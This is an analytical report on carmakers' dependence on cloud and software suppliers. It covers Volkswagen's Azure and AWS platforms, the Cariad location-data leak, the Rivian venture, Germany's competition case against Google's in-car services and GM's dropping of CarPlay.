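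But containers make up only part of a connected service. Suppose an owner taps a button in the app to warm up the car. A program in a container receives the request, checks with an access service that this person may control this car, and passes the command to a gateway, which keeps a secure connection open to each vehicle. The car reports that the heating is on, and a database stores the report. Cariad could copy the program to another cloud in an afternoon, but it would also have to rewrite the access rules, copy the database while it was still changing, and move every car to a new gateway. Each car would need the new gateway's address and would have to trust its certificate. Some cars would be in underground garages or abroad when the instruction to switch went out, so the old gateway would have to keep running until the last of them had moved over.

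Cariad's container system is portable, but the platform around it uses Microsoft's Azure for networking and access management, and GitHub, which Microsoft owns, for source code. The factory platform looks harder to move, because the 2019 plan relied on a long list of AWS products.

| Component | Use at Volkswagen | What a move would involve |
|---|---|---|
| Containers on Kubernetes | Connected car services | Run them on another provider's Kubernetes, then rebuild access rules and networks |
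| Azure IoT services | Link between cars and cloud | Redirect the cars and replace the software that manages them |
| Amazon S3 storage | Factory data lake | Copy very large amounts of data; many rivals offer compatible storage |
| AWS IoT SiteWise and Greengrass | Collecting data from machines | Describe the machines again in another system and reconnect them |
| Amazon SageMaker | Training AI models | Rewrite the training process; the finished models may be reusable |
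| AWS Outposts | AWS hardware inside plants | Replace the equipment on site |

A provider can also withdraw a managed service. The 2019 plan named AWS IoT Analytics, which AWS shut down in December 2025. Any factory still using it had to replace it by AWS's deadline. With open-source software, a customer can keep running the old version as long as it has people to maintain it.

Toyota Connected needed four months to move one emergency service, and Cariad's platform carries more than 200 products. Many of these are surely simpler, and teams could move them in parallel, but moving everything off Microsoft's cloud would probably take years. The EU's Data Act now gives customers a right to switch cloud providers, but Volkswagen would still have to rewrite code to do so. Its best protection against Microsoft is its ability to move some services, or start new ones elsewhere, if the price rises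 too far.

### European clouds

Both of Volkswagen's large cloud providers are American, which has become a political question in Germany. One critic is LfD Niedersachsen, the data protection authority of Volkswagen's home state, Lower Saxony. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht 2024*, warned that the state government's reliance on Microsoft for office software could lead to ever deeper dependence. Its *Tätigkeitsbericht 2025* urged companies as well as public bodies to use trustworthy European technology.

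Volkswagen acknowledges part of the risk in the privacy notice for its website, which AWS hosts. According to the notice, AWS encrypts the data and processes it only in the European Union, but Volkswagen can't rule out access from the United States because AWS is an American company. The notice covers data from website visitors, not from cars, but the same reasoning would apply to any readable data that an American company holds for a carmaker.

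A European provider could run Cariad's containers and store its data, but it would have more trouble replacing the factory services. Volkswagen's latest commitments there favour AWS, and the 2025 extension runs until about 2030. Each tool that runs on the factory cloud also adds to the work of leaving. One such tool, as AWS described in 2026, is Genius, the group's central platform for generative AI, which factory staff use to look up technical data when a machine breaks down.

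### The exposed location data

A data leak showed how little the choice of cloud host can matter. In late December 2024, Der Spiegel reported that outsiders had been able to access detailed data from about 800,000 electric Volkswagens, Audis, Seats and Skodas. Several terabytes of the data were in Amazon's cloud storage. A whistleblower had found the data and alerted the Chaos Computer Club, a German association of hackers and security researchers.

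Cariad made the mistake. It operated the cloud environment, according to SiliconANGLE's *Location data from 800,000 Volkswagen vehicles exposed by cloud misconfiguration* (2024), and Techzine's *Volkswagen data breach highlights major privacy risks* traced the leak to wrong settings in two of Cariad's applications. Outsiders could get a memory dump from one of them. A memory dump is a copy of everything in a program's working memory at one moment, which engineers use to find faults. heise online's *Stored in the cloud* reported that this one contained the access keys to the Amazon storage. Anyone who found the file could use the keys to open the storage as if they were Cariad. This required no fault at Amazon, because the keys were valid.

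The location data for 460,000 of the cars were precise enough to reveal a good deal about their drivers. For Volkswagen and Seat models, the positions were accurate to ten centimetres. Der Spiegel's reporters used the data to track two German politicians, and the data also covered 35 of the Hamburg police's electric cars, according to Motor1. Some records could be linked to owners' names, addresses and phone numbers. The error had entered Cariad's systems in the summer and gone unnoticed for months, Digital Trends reported. The club told Cariad about it on 26 November, and Cariad fixed it within a day.

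Cariad and its critics disagreed about how serious this was. Cariad said the researchers had to get past several safeguards and combine different data sets, and that it had never combined data in a way that would identify people. Der Spiegel thought a bored teenager could have managed it. Cariad may well have kept the data sets apart in its own work, but that gave little protection once an outsider could reach several of them. Cariad found no sign that anyone except the club had used the data.

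A stronger objection to Cariad's conduct concerns its reason for collecting the data, which it said was to improve batteries and their software. Battery engineers need to know about temperature, charging and perhaps the climate where a car is driven, but it is hard to see why they would need its parking position to within ten centimetres. Cariad decided what to collect, how precisely and for how long, and Amazon stored whatever Cariad sent.

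European law makes a similar distinction. The "controller" decides why and how to use personal data, while a "processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. In an answer about the leak, published by the European Parliament, the European Commission said that controllers must collect no more data than they need, secure it and report breaches to the national authority. The Lower Saxony authority described the case as a breach at Volkswagen AG, the parent company, and opened an investigation. Amazon hosted the data and Cariad controlled access to it, but the regulator asked Volkswagen for an explanation.

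Judging by the authority's published figures, the investigation has not led to a large fine. The authority imposed about €705,000 in fines in all of 2025, so any penalty for Volkswagen that year was smaller. The law allows fines of up to 2% of worldwide annual turnover for poor security, which for Volkswagen would be several billion euros.

Volkswagen has handled a newer collection of data more carefully. It wanted to start using short recordings from customers' cars in 2025 to improve driver assistance, and it informed the regulators before it began. A car sends a recording only in certain situations, such as emergency braking, and only if the user has agreed. Volkswagen could make these choices regardless of which company hosted the recordings.

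### Cariad's delays and losses

Volkswagen's larger difficulties were with the software in the car. Cariad had to develop one operating system and one electronic design for all the group's brands, from Skoda to Porsche, while finishing separate software for cars already in development. It employed engineers from several brands, each with its own habits and deadlines, and had to satisfy all of those brands.

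The software delays pushed the launch of Porsche's electric Macan from 2023 to 2024 and also held up the related Audi Q6 e-tron. Diess lost his job as chief executive in 2022, and the press widely named the software problems as one of the reasons. Cariad reported an operating loss of about €2.1 billion for 2022 and about €2.4 billion for each of the next two years. Some of that was investment, because a software company has to pay its programmers before it can charge for the product. But after three years and about €6.9 billion in losses, Volkswagen still had no common operating system.

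Cariad has had a narrower role since Volkswagen dropped the in-house plan in 2023. It opened a campus in Berlin on 23 June 2026, according to Auto Bild's *VW-Tochter Cariad forscht in Berlin am Auto der Zukunft* (2026). Autohaus' *VW-Softwaresparte* describes its work there as AI for automated driving and infotainment.

Renting from Microsoft neither caused these failures nor could have prevented them. Azure gave Cariad computers and tools, but the hard part was getting a dozen brands to agree on a software design and making it work with the brakes, the battery and the screen.

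### The venture with Rivian

Rivian had a working design in which a few computers run the whole car, which Volkswagen lacked. But Rivian was short of money, with a net loss of $5.4 billion in 2023. In November 2024 the two companies started an equally owned joint venture to develop electronics and software for both. Volkswagen committed up to $5.8 billion by 2027.

The $5.8 billion covers shares and loans as well as technology. Volkswagen first lent Rivian $1 billion through a note that converts into shares. When the venture started, Volkswagen paid about $1.3 billion for its half and a licence to Rivian's existing technology. The remaining $3.5 billion was to follow in shares and loans, much of it only if the partners met technical and financial targets. Volkswagen can sell its shares and expects to get its loans back, so it could lose far less than $5.8 billion if the venture disappoints.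 If Rivian fails, Volkswagen could lose more than it paid for the technology.

The loan Volkswagen made to Rivian in October 2026 is for $1 billion over ten years, according to Vimal (2026) in *Rivian gets $1bn long-term funding from Volkswagen*. The interest rate is fixed at 6.03%, or about $60 million a year on the full amount, and Rivian owes no payments until October 2028, according to Castillo (2026) in *Rivian Gets $1B Volkswagen Loan, No Payments Until 2028*. The only security is Rivian's stake in the venture. If Rivian could not repay, Volkswagen would have a claim on the half of the venture it does not already own. That half is worth more to Volkswagen than to almost any other lender because the venture writes Volkswagen's software.

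The rights to the technology are less favourable to Volkswagen. A licence lets it use Rivian's existing code, but does not by itself settle who could use and maintain the venture's later code if the partners separated. Rivian also keeps some newer products outside the original deal. It is licensing parts of its AI assistant to Volkswagen through the venture, and the small electric ID.EVERY1 will probably be the first Volkswagen to have it, according to Castillo (2026), in *Rivian Is Licensing Rivian Assistant AI Tech to Volkswagen*. Drivers use the assistant every day, and Volkswagen had meant to write that kind of software itself.

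The venture also affects the factory cloud. Assembly workers load software into each new car, and Volkswagen wants its AWS-based platform to do more of this. The platform will have to work with the electronics the venture designs. Amazon was an early investor in Rivian, so one of Volkswagen's cloud providers has a financial interest in its software partner. There is no evidence that Amazon has used this to influence Volkswagen.

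### Bargaining after Cariad

Volkswagen lost time and money when Cariad failed, abandoned its plan, and then paid Rivian, another carmaker, for the kind of technology it had tried to develop itself. The record does not show that Cariad's failure forced Volkswagen to accept bad terms. Volkswagen might have paid less if its own software had worked, but no one outside the talks knows what Rivian would have accepted. With working software, Volkswagen might not have talked to Rivian at all.

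The known terms of Volkswagen's deal with Rivian look balanced. Volkswagen got half the venture, tied later payments to results and took security for its loan. Rivian also had weak alternatives in 2024, since it needed cash to bring its cheaper R2 model to market.

Volkswagen also partnered with Xpeng, agreeing in 2023 to buy about 5% of the company for $700 million, and the two developed an electronic design for Volkswagens sold in China. On 26 October 2026, Castillo (2026) reported in *VW May Swap Rivian Software for China Stack in Europe* that Volkswagen might use the software from that design in most of its next Volkswagen, Skoda and Cupra models in Europe. The Chinese technology is cheaper, according to Industriemagazin's *VW hat Milliarden in Rivian investiert*. Three days later, Volkswagen's finance chief said the company was still keeping one design for Western markets and another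 for China. Castillo (2026) wrote in *Volkswagen SSP Will Run on Rivian Software Starting in 2029* that the SSP, the group's next common base for electric cars, would arrive in 2029 with Rivian software.

Volkswagen may really have considered replacing Rivian's software with Xpeng's, or someone may have wanted Rivian to think so. Either way, the possibility is useful to Volkswagen while the SSP is still in development. Once the cars are on sale, Volkswagen will be locked in, and Rivian will have more opportunity to demand better terms. Xpeng's software couldn't replace Rivian's in the United States, which bans connected-car software from companies with close ties to China, starting with 2027 models. In Europe, the switch would leave Volkswagen dependent on Xpeng instead of Rivian, unless Volkswagen's own engineers can maintain the code.

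Rivian is in a better position than when it signed with Volkswagen. Its revenue rose 38% to $2.16 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with growth in both car deliveries and software, according to *Rivian steigert Umsatz dank R2 und VW-Partnerschaft* (2026). But much of the software business comes from Volkswagen, and losing most of the group's European models would take away Rivian's best evidence that other carmakers can use its technology.

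## Google's in-car services and the German competition case

Volvo, Renault and Ford chose Google's operating system for their cars, along with its maps, app store and voice assistant, while Volkswagen wanted its own system. The three carmakers got software that drivers already knew, on terms that Google largely set. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, began investigating those terms in 2022, and Google promised to change them in April 2025.

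### An open operating system and a licensed bundle

Google publishes the source code of Android Automotive OS, and carmakers can change it and use it in their cars without paying Google. The code starts the screen, runs apps, plays sound and gives programs a standard way to read or change things in the car, such as the cabin temperature. It does not include Google Maps, the Google Play app store or Google Assistant. A carmaker that wants those three must sign a contract with Google, which licenses them as Google Automotive Services.

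A carmaker can use Android without signing Google's contract. BMW has sold cars with Android but without Google's bundle since 2023, and Rivian also built its software on Android without it. Both had to find maps, a voice assistant and apps elsewhere. Apps are the difficult part, because many Android apps rely on Google's own code for functions such as receiving notifications, and the open-source version of Android doesn't include that code. A developer may have to adapt an app for one brand of car and may decide it isn't worth the effort.

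Carmakers pay Google to license the bundle, and Google has paid some of them a share of the advertising revenue from Google Assistant. Drivers sign in with a Google account to download apps or see their saved places, while the carmaker usually has a separate account for its own phone app and subscriptions.

The carmaker decides which of the car's readings an app may use, but it has little control over what Google learns from a driver's searches. In a separate German case that ended in October 2023, Google agreed to give users more choice over whether it combines their personal data from different services. The agreement covers more than 25 services, including Google Assistant, according to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Alphabet/Google*. Drivers make this choice without the carmaker's involvement.

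### What Volvo, Renault and Ford gained

Volvo's sister brand Polestar launched the first car with built-in Google services, the Polestar 2, in 2020. Volvo followed with an electric XC40. Volvo sells roughly 700,000 cars a year, less than a tenth of Toyota's total, so it has fewer cars over which to spread the cost of its own navigation system.

Accenture, a consulting firm, and Google Cloud claimed in 2026 that Volvo had cut the cost of its infotainment features by 40%. Both companies sell services to carmakers, so they stand to gain from the claim, though a large saving is plausible for a company of Volvo's size. A carmaker that saves money this way can still lose bargaining power, because it no longer writes the features it would need if it left Google.

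The Renault-Nissan-Mitsubishi alliance agreed in 2018 to use Google's system. In Renault's electric Mégane, on sale since 2022, Google Maps reads the battery's charge, estimates how much will be left on arrival and adds charging stops to the route. Renault widened the partnership in 2022 to include software outside the infotainment system, with Google Cloud as a main supplier of computing.

Ford chose Google for both cloud and in-car services in a single six-year agreement in February 2021. Google Cloud became its preferred cloud provider, and millions of Ford and Lincoln cars were to run Android with Google's apps from 2023. The first of them, the Lincoln Nautilus, reached American buyers in early 2024. Its system offered Amazon's Alexa alongside Google Assistant, so Ford could use Google's services and still give drivers a rival assistant, at least in the United States.

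A combined deal can bring a better price and let engineers from both companies work on the car and the data centre together. It also gives Google two products that Ford would find hard to replace, so a dispute over the car's screen could affect talks about cloud computing, and vice versa. Ford's original six-year deal ends in early 2027, and the terms of any renewal may show which side has gained.

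### TomTom's complaint

The case against Google's contracts began when TomTom, a Dutch competitor that sells maps and navigation software to carmakers, complained to the Bundeskartellamt on 4 August 2021, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Germany*. The authority opened its investigation on 14 February 2022.

In 2021, the German parliament added Section 19a to the Competition Act to cover the largest digital companies. It lets the competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibit certain practices by a company once the authority has found that the company has "paramount significance for competition across markets". The authority made that finding about Google's parent, Alphabet, on 30 December 2021.

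Ordinary competition law often requires an authority to show how a practice shuts rivals out. Wolters Kluwer's *Google's Automotive Services under the Scope of Section 19a ARC*, a legal commentary, explains that Section 19a presumes such effects, so the company has to prove that its conduct is objectively justified. The law firm Noerr wrote in *German Federal Cartel Office* (2023) that the law is meant to allow early action. That suited the case about cars, because Google's services were still spreading and many carmakers used something else.

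### How the terms steered carmakers

On 21 June 2023 the Bundeskartellamt sent Google its preliminary assessment. *Statement of objections issued against various of Google's practices* (2023) sets out the terms the authority meant to prohibit. The authority was concerned that Google's terms made rival products less attractive to carmakers, even though Google had not banned TomTom or Amazon from the car outright.

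The main objection was to Google's standard practice of licensing Maps, Play and Assistant only as a bundle. Noerr describes the danger as leverage, meaning that Google could use a service with a strong position to win customers for a weaker one.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a carmaker values Google Assistant at €10 per car and a rival assistant at €12. If Google sold its assistant alone for €6 and the rival charged €7, the carmaker would choose the rival, because it would gain €5 per car instead of €4. When Google Assistant is bundled with the maps the carmaker needs, the carmaker gets it anyway. Adding the rival assistant would then cost €7 but improve the car by only €2, so the rival would have to charge less than €2 to make the sale, even though its product is better.

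Google's contracts also required carmakers to set its services as the default or display them ahead of other apps. A carmaker could also install TomTom's navigation, but a driver who pressed the map button would get Google's. People tend to use the service that is preset or shown first, which Wolters Kluwer calls status quo bias. This makes a second service poor value for the carmaker. If a carmaker pays €20 per car for another map and one driver in twenty uses it, the carmaker spends €400 per user.

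Under the third term, Google agreed to share advertising revenue from Google Assistant with some carmakers if they installed no other voice assistant on the same system. A carmaker could turn the money down, but it would then lose its share on every car with a second assistant, including cars whose owners never used it. If the share were €3 per car each year and one driver in five used the second assistant, the assistant's supplier would have to pay the carmaker €15 a year for each of those drivers to make up the loss. A small supplier could hardly afford that, even with a better product.

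The authority also objected to limits on how Google's services worked with other companies' software. Its example was a rival voice assistant that could not control navigation in Google Maps, or could do so only in part. A driver who asked that assistant for the way home would have to finish setting the route by hand. This limited connection to Google Maps would make the rival assistant seem worse when the carmaker tested it.

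A related investigation dealt with Google Maps Platform, through which businesses license maps, traffic information and place search. Google's terms restricted using these with other companies' maps. Hervé says in *CRA successfully assisted client in investigation into Google's conduct* that the authority found the terms in effect tied Google's place search to Google's own map. Hervé works for CRA, an economic consultancy that TomTom had hired for the case.

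The tie mattered to carmakers because people search for restaurants and car parks by name, and the authority considered Google's position in that kind of search unique. A carmaker might prefer TomTom's map for its lane guidance but want to use Google's search with it, and under the old terms it had to choose one or the other. Digital Policy Alert lists two other restrictions the authority examined. One stopped customers from using Google's services in products that closely resembled Google's own, and the other barred the services from built-in car systems unless certain conditions were met. Together, these would have made it hard for a carmaker to write its own navigation app with Google's data.

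These terms resembled those Google had used on phones. The European Commission had already ruled against Google's contracts with Android phone makers, and the Bundeskartellamt wrote that such default settings had helped Google expand and secure its position on phones.

### Google's fight to keep its plans secret

The authority wanted TomTom to read the assessment and comment on it. On 25 July 2023, Google objected to the disclosure of 28 passages, arguing that they would give a direct competitor a significant advantage. The two sides settled 19 of these, and the Federal Court of Justice ruled on the other nine on 20 February 2024. The court let TomTom see all of these except one verbatim quotation from Google's internal documents, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Disclosure of Trade and Business Secrets in German Antitrust Investigations*.

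Google's concern was understandable, since TomTom bids for the same carmakers' business. The court replied that a competitor knows the market and can tell the authority how a clause works in practice, but only if the competitor sees the exact wording. TomTom also had to keep the information confidential under threat of criminal penalties.

The ruling gives a rare hint of what these contracts contain. Google had tried to keep confidential passages about default settings, rights of access to data, payment models and a link to its cloud services. One passage dealt with Google's internal thinking about changing how it charged for licences. The ruling does not disclose the details, so it does not show that Google intended to raise prices. But a carmaker whose cars already depend on Google's software has good reason to worry about a new payment model, because a hold-up would begin with such a change.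 The cloud passage is also relevant to Ford's combined agreement, though no public evidence shows that Google made Ford buy one product to get the other.

### From the first offer to binding commitments

Google had made its first offer by the time the court ruled. On 20 December 2023 the Bundeskartellamt began a market test, asking carmakers and Google's competitors for their views on the proposals. Its *Google Automotive Services proceeding* (2023) describes three products that Google would sell separately while continuing to offer the bundle.

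Google's offer included a software kit with which a carmaker could build navigation equivalent to Google Maps, the Play app store, and an AI voice assistant for cars called Cloud Custom Assistant. The kit and the assistant were new products that required more work from carmakers than the finished Google apps but gave them more freedom. For example, a carmaker that built its own navigation could choose how it looked. The authority said the decisive question was whether the offer would really unbundle the services.

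The Bundeskartellamt was evidently not satisfied at first. Digital Policy Alert's *Germany* records a further preliminary assessment on 30 October 2024, which repeated the concerns about bundling, interoperability and payments for exclusivity. Google offered its final commitments in February 2025, and the authority made them binding on 9 April. Google thus avoided a potentially hefty fine, according to Reuters' *German regulator ends probe into Google's in-car services after agreed remedies* (2025). The Bundeskartellamt's *Google will stop restricting competition in connection with Google Automotive Services* (2025) sets out the main changes.

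| Earlier term | Google's commitment | Example of a new choice |
|---|---|---|
| Maps, Play and Assistant only as a bundle | License each service separately as well | Take the app store and use another company's maps |
| Google's services as default or shown first | Remove these terms | Let the map button open TomTom |
| Advertising revenue for carmakers that install only Google Assistant | Remove the condition | Add a second assistant without losing the payment for that reason |
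| Limits on working with other services | Create the technical conditions for interoperability | Let another assistant set a route in Google Maps |
| Limits on combining Google's map services with others | Remove the restrictions | Show Google's place information on another company's map |

The value of the first of these depends on the price. In the invented example, the rival assistant cost €7 and was worth €2 more to the carmaker than Google's. If leaving out Google Assistant saves the carmaker €6, the rival costs only €1 extra, so it is worth buying. If Google prices the separate services so that leaving out the assistant saves only €2, the rival costs €5 extra, and the carmaker stays with the bundle although it is free to leave. The authority gave no prices in its announcement. Hervé mentions strong safeguards against circumvention, which could cover such pricing, but as TomTom's consultant,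 Hervé is likely to view the result favourably.

The technical commitment is also hard to monitor. A competitor can read a contract to confirm that a clause has been removed, but it is much harder to prove that a rival assistant responds slowly because Google gave it a poor connection to Maps, since the carmaker's code could equally be at fault.

### Effects outside Germany

The Bundeskartellamt has power only in Germany, but it concluded that the commitments cover the whole European market. They apply to systems in passenger cars that are registered in Germany or may be in the future. Because the EU has common rules for registering cars, a car sold in France can in principle be registered in Germany as well.

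It also expected an effect outside Europe, because carmakers usually develop one infotainment system and sell it in many countries. If Renault, for example, built a version with another company's voice assistant, it would have little reason to develop a separate version for Brazil.

That argument is weaker for the United States. Ford sells many pickups there that it would never offer in Germany, and Google has made no promise about those. Google could in theory insist on the full bundle for American models. Ford would then have to decide whether different software for Europe was worth the expense, and might well keep the bundle everywhere so that its cars could share one system.

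The Maps Platform commitments have a different scope, covering at least every customer with a billing address in the European Economic Area (the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein).

### Whom the case helps

Jebelli (2025), a competition lawyer with clients in the technology industry, argues in *Google's German Antitrust Commitments on Auto and Maps* that cases like this let competitors use the state to raise their profits. TomTom once sold navigation devices for up to €500 and charged extra for new maps and live traffic, until phones provided all of this for free. In Jebelli's view, TomTom lost to a better product and then asked a regulator to make Google help it compete again.

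Jebelli's most substantial argument for Google concerns investment. Google built and maintains its database of places, and rivals are now allowed to show that information on their own maps. If the combination confuses drivers, they may blame Google. The company may also have less reason to improve a database that its competitors can use, and it may raise its licence fees because customers can use the licensed data to compete with it. Jebelli also regrets that the benefits of close integration between Google's services could be lost, since a company that makes both the assistant and the map can make them work together without needing an outsider's agreement.

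Jebelli sees the commitments as part of a wider European trend. In February 2025 the EU's highest court ruled in a dispute between Google and the energy company Enel, which wanted Google to make its charging app work on Android Auto, Google's phone projection system. Italy's competition authority had sided with Enel in 2021. Jebelli reads the ruling as requiring Google, with exceptions, to develop software for companies that want to reach its users. The judgment may have encouraged Google to settle in Germany, but the German investigation was already three years old by then and rested mainly on a different law.

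Jebelli's criticism applies better to the map database than to the car bundle, because a carmaker that licenses Maps without Assistant pays for everything it takes from Google. Jebelli finds the unbundling less troubling, and objects mainly that Google's rivals can still do what Google no longer can.

TomTom clearly hoped to gain from the case, and it paid for economists to support the investigation. Carmakers may also gain. The separate licences strengthen their position in talks with Google, because a carmaker unhappy with the price of one service can now threaten to drop only that one. Before, it would have had to give up all three, and Google had little reason to believe that a carmaker would risk annoying its drivers by removing Google Maps. Being able to threaten to drop a single service can lower the price even for a carmaker that keeps the whole bundle.

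No large carmaker led the complaint in public. Perhaps carmakers liked the bundle or did not want to quarrel with a supplier they needed. Some were also receiving advertising money from Google. Jebelli thinks they simply wanted Google's services. Many did, but MacDuffie and colleagues found others declining the bundle in early 2024, so a carmaker could want Google Maps without wanting the whole package.

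### Use of the separate services, and Gemini

Journalists doubted from the start that carmakers would mix services from different suppliers. In *Antitrust pressure*, the German technology site heise suggested that carmakers might find Google's package more practical. In *Google lifts restrictions on digital car products* (2025), DPA also said it was unclear whether carmakers would buy from several suppliers. Each extra supplier brings another contract and more testing, and the carmaker has to work out which supplier is responsible for a fault, such as a voice assistant directing a driver to the wrong town.

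No carmaker seems to have announced that it dropped part of the bundle because of the German commitments. Some have bought parts of Google's technology separately, but their deals are weak evidence that the commitments worked. Mercedes-Benz said in February 2023 that it would build navigation under its own brand with Google's map data. That was more than two years before the commitments, although the investigation was already under way. Rivian added Google's maps to its own navigation in 2025, but it sells its cars in North America and had never used the bundle.

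The Mercedes agreement slightly complicates the authority's case because it suggests that a carmaker with a strong brand and many software engineers could already get Google's map data without the full package. The remedy would then matter most to smaller or less skilled carmakers, which also gain most from a finished package and have the fewest people to assemble a different one.

It is still early to judge, because carmakers choose their infotainment suppliers years before a model goes on sale. A company that started planning in April 2025 might not have the car in showrooms until 2028. Volvo, Renault and Ford also have many cars on the road that will need Google's updates whichever supplier they choose for their next models.

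Google has been replacing Google Assistant with Gemini, its AI model. In May 2025 it said that Gemini would come to cars with its built-in services, and Volvo expected to be among the first carmakers to offer it. A conversational assistant can summarise messages, explain a warning light using the owner's manual and find a charger near a café. If drivers come to do most things by talking, the choice of assistant will matter more than the choice of map or app store, and any new payment for excluding rival assistants would also matter more.

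The authority's announcement of the commitments names Google Assistant but not Gemini. If the binding terms do not cover a successor, Google could keep its promises about a product that drivers no longer use. The authority would have grounds to step in again under a law designed to stop such problems early, but it would need a new case, and the last one took more than three years.

Carmakers can also buy Gemini through Google Cloud and build their own assistant with it, as Mercedes-Benz has done using a Google Cloud product based on the model. The carmaker then chooses the assistant's name, decides which services it recommends and can later switch to another company's model. The carmaker still pays Google for every conversation, and its assistant can set a route in Google Maps only through the connection that Google promised in the German case.

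## General Motors, Apple and the fight over the car's screen

Most carmakers that use Google's in-car software also let drivers connect a phone and use its apps on the car's screen instead. In 2023 General Motors (GM), the largest American carmaker, began leaving Apple CarPlay and Android Auto out of its new electric cars because it wanted drivers to use a built-in system it had developed with Google. GM has kept CarPlay and Android Auto in its petrol cars, but its chief executive, Mary Barra, said in 2025 that those cars would lose them too.

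### What the phone takes over

Because CarPlay runs on the iPhone, it uses the phone's data plan, compass and GPS, as Fortune (2015) reported of an early version in a Chevrolet Corvette. Apple explained in a talk for developers that the iPhone normally sends the car a single stream of video. The car decodes the video, shows it on the screen and sends the driver's input back to the phone.

The carmaker supplies the screen but learns little about what the driver does on it. A search for a tyre shop, for example, goes from the phone to the company that runs the map app. The carmaker still knows a good deal about the journey because the car has its own modem and sensors.

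| Information | With CarPlay | With GM's built-in system |
|---|---|---|
| Place searches and routes | Company behind the map app | Google, for Google Maps; the car can use the route for charging and driver assistance |
| Music and podcasts | Company behind the audio app | Company behind the audio app, which runs on GM's system |
| Purchases in apps | Company behind the app, and Apple if it handles the payment | Company behind the app, and Google or GM if either handles the payment |
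| Speed, braking and the car's location | GM, through the car's modem | GM, through the car's modem |

The carmaker mainly loses knowledge of the driver's intentions. It can see from its own data that a car stopped at a petrol station, but the map company also knows that the driver compared three stations first. Only the map company can sell advertising on that search.

Carmakers have found it hard to charge drivers for using phone apps on the car's screen. BMW once charged American drivers $80 a year to use CarPlay but dropped the fee in 2019 after complaints.

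CarPlay Ultra, which Apple launched with Aston Martin in May 2025, extends Apple's design to all the driver's screens, including the speedometer and fuel gauge. Drivers can also change the temperature or radio station without leaving Apple's interface. The system works only over a wireless connection. The phone sends the design of the gauges to the car in advance, and the car draws them from its own readings, so the speedometer keeps working if the phone's battery dies. Apple therefore doesn't need a record of the car's speed to display it. But the carmaker gives up much of its control over how the screens look, and drivers rarely open the carmaker's own menus.

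### GM's decisions from 2023 to 2026

GM announced on 31 March 2023 that it would drop both phone systems from future electric cars, starting with the 2024 Chevrolet Blazer EV. Drivers could still play music from their phones over Bluetooth. Blazer buyers would get Google Maps and Google Assistant at no extra cost for eight years, according to S&P Global Mobility, a research firm.

For the next two years, GM defended its decision to drop Apple CarPlay. Perez (2024) reported in *GM Swears Ditching Apple CarPlay Was Still the Right Move* that the company's head of software spoke of a "strong conviction" in November 2024 and ruled out reversing the decision. GM also put an end to the only aftermarket kit that added CarPlay to its electric cars, according to Carscoops.

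In October 2025, Barra told The Verge's podcast *Decoder* that petrol cars would also lose phone projection. When the host asked why they still had it, she called it "a question of timing", according to the transcript quoted in *Why GM Will Give You Gemini But Not CarPlay* (2025). Petrol models would lose it at their next redesign or mid-cycle refresh, according to The Truth About Cars' *General Motors To Fully Ditch Apple CarPlay, Android Auto UPDATED*.

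In a more cautious written statement, GM said that both systems would stay in all its petrol cars "for the foreseeable future" and that the change would come gradually, with a new central computer. That computer will go into both electric and petrol cars, starting with the Cadillac Escalade IQ in 2028, according to S&P Global's *GM to introduce centralized vehicle computing platform in 2028* (2025). The Escalade IQ is electric and already lacks CarPlay, so the first real test of the plan will be a petrol model with the new computer.

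By the summer of 2026 GM seemed less sure. Carscoops' *GM's Big CarPlay And Android Auto Funeral Keeps Getting Postponed* (2026) found that Cadillac's website still listed both phone systems as standard on several 2027 electric models. A Cadillac representative said the brand was adjusting its plans for electric cars "based on customer feedback", but still giving priority to the built-in system. In September, Hively's *GM's breakup with CarPlay and Android Auto has one exception* (2026) named the 2027 Cadillac Lyriq as the only exception. The Lyriq went on sale before the 2023 decision and has had CarPlay from the start.

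On 15 September GM presented a new interface for the 2027 Chevrolet Silverado and GMC Sierra pickups that includes CarPlay and Android Auto. The phone's content appears in a large window next to GM's own apps, such as its towing app. Ismail (2026) expected in *GM Finally Gave Up the Fight Against CarPlay and Android Auto* that drivers would not be able to expand this window to fill the screen. GM said in its press release that it would bring the interface to its other models and had built it for electric, petrol and diesel vehicles. Several journalists took this as a hint that CarPlay would return to GM's electric cars.

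Six days later GM confirmed that it would not bring CarPlay back to its EVs, according to AppleInsider's *GM confirms CarPlay still isn't coming back to its EVs* (2026). The trucks are therefore at most a partial retreat. They contradict Barra's reported rule that petrol models would lose CarPlay when GM next updated them, but are consistent with the written statement, which tied the removal to the new computer. GM could still drop phone projection from petrol cars after 2028.

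GM has also limited its risk by dropping CarPlay from its electric cars, which are a small part of its American sales. It has so far kept CarPlay in its full-size pickups, which bring in much of its profit. Without it, truck buyers who insist on CarPlay could go to Ford or Ram.

### Integration, safety and subscriptions

GM mainly argues that phone and car interfaces don't work well together. Baris Cetinok, a GM software executive, gave the example of a driver towing a trailer who has to switch to a different interface to choose a podcast and then switch back. MacRumors' *GM Again Attempts to Explain Its Decision to Drop CarPlay* also quotes his complaint that the phone's map "doesn't really talk to my car". An electric car's map should have access to the battery's charge level, and a hands-free driving system works better with information about which exit the driver wants.

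A built-in map does have these advantages, but GM could offer one without removing the phone's. The new truck interface shows GM's towing app and CarPlay side by side. Apple Maps can also read the battery level and plan charging stops in some electric cars from other makers. GM already combines CarPlay with its own software in the trucks and the Lyriq, so leaving CarPlay out of its other electric cars is a commercial choice.

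9to5Mac reported that Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, called the removal of CarPlay "a very Jobsian approach". Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, was known for dropping old technology, such as the floppy drive, before customers were ready. But most drivers who lose CarPlay don't think of it as old, and buyers of the first iMac, which had no floppy drive, had newer ways to move their files.

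GM has also argued that its own system is safer. In December 2023, one of its managers told MotorTrend that phone projection often loses its connection and that drivers then pick up their phones. The manager admitted that GM had not tested this claim, and GM later said that articles had misrepresented its position. Barra raised the issue of driver distraction again in 2025.

Independent research only partly supports GM. In 2020 the British road safety charity IAM RoadSmart found that drivers in a simulator reacted more than 50% more slowly while using CarPlay by touch. That is a good reason to worry about touchscreens, but the study did not compare CarPlay with a carmaker's own screen. A 2018 study for the AAA Foundation, an American road safety charity, made that comparison and found that drivers entered a destination 31% faster with CarPlay or Android Auto than with the built-in systems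 of five cars. Built-in systems have improved since then, so neither study settles whether GM's current software is safer.

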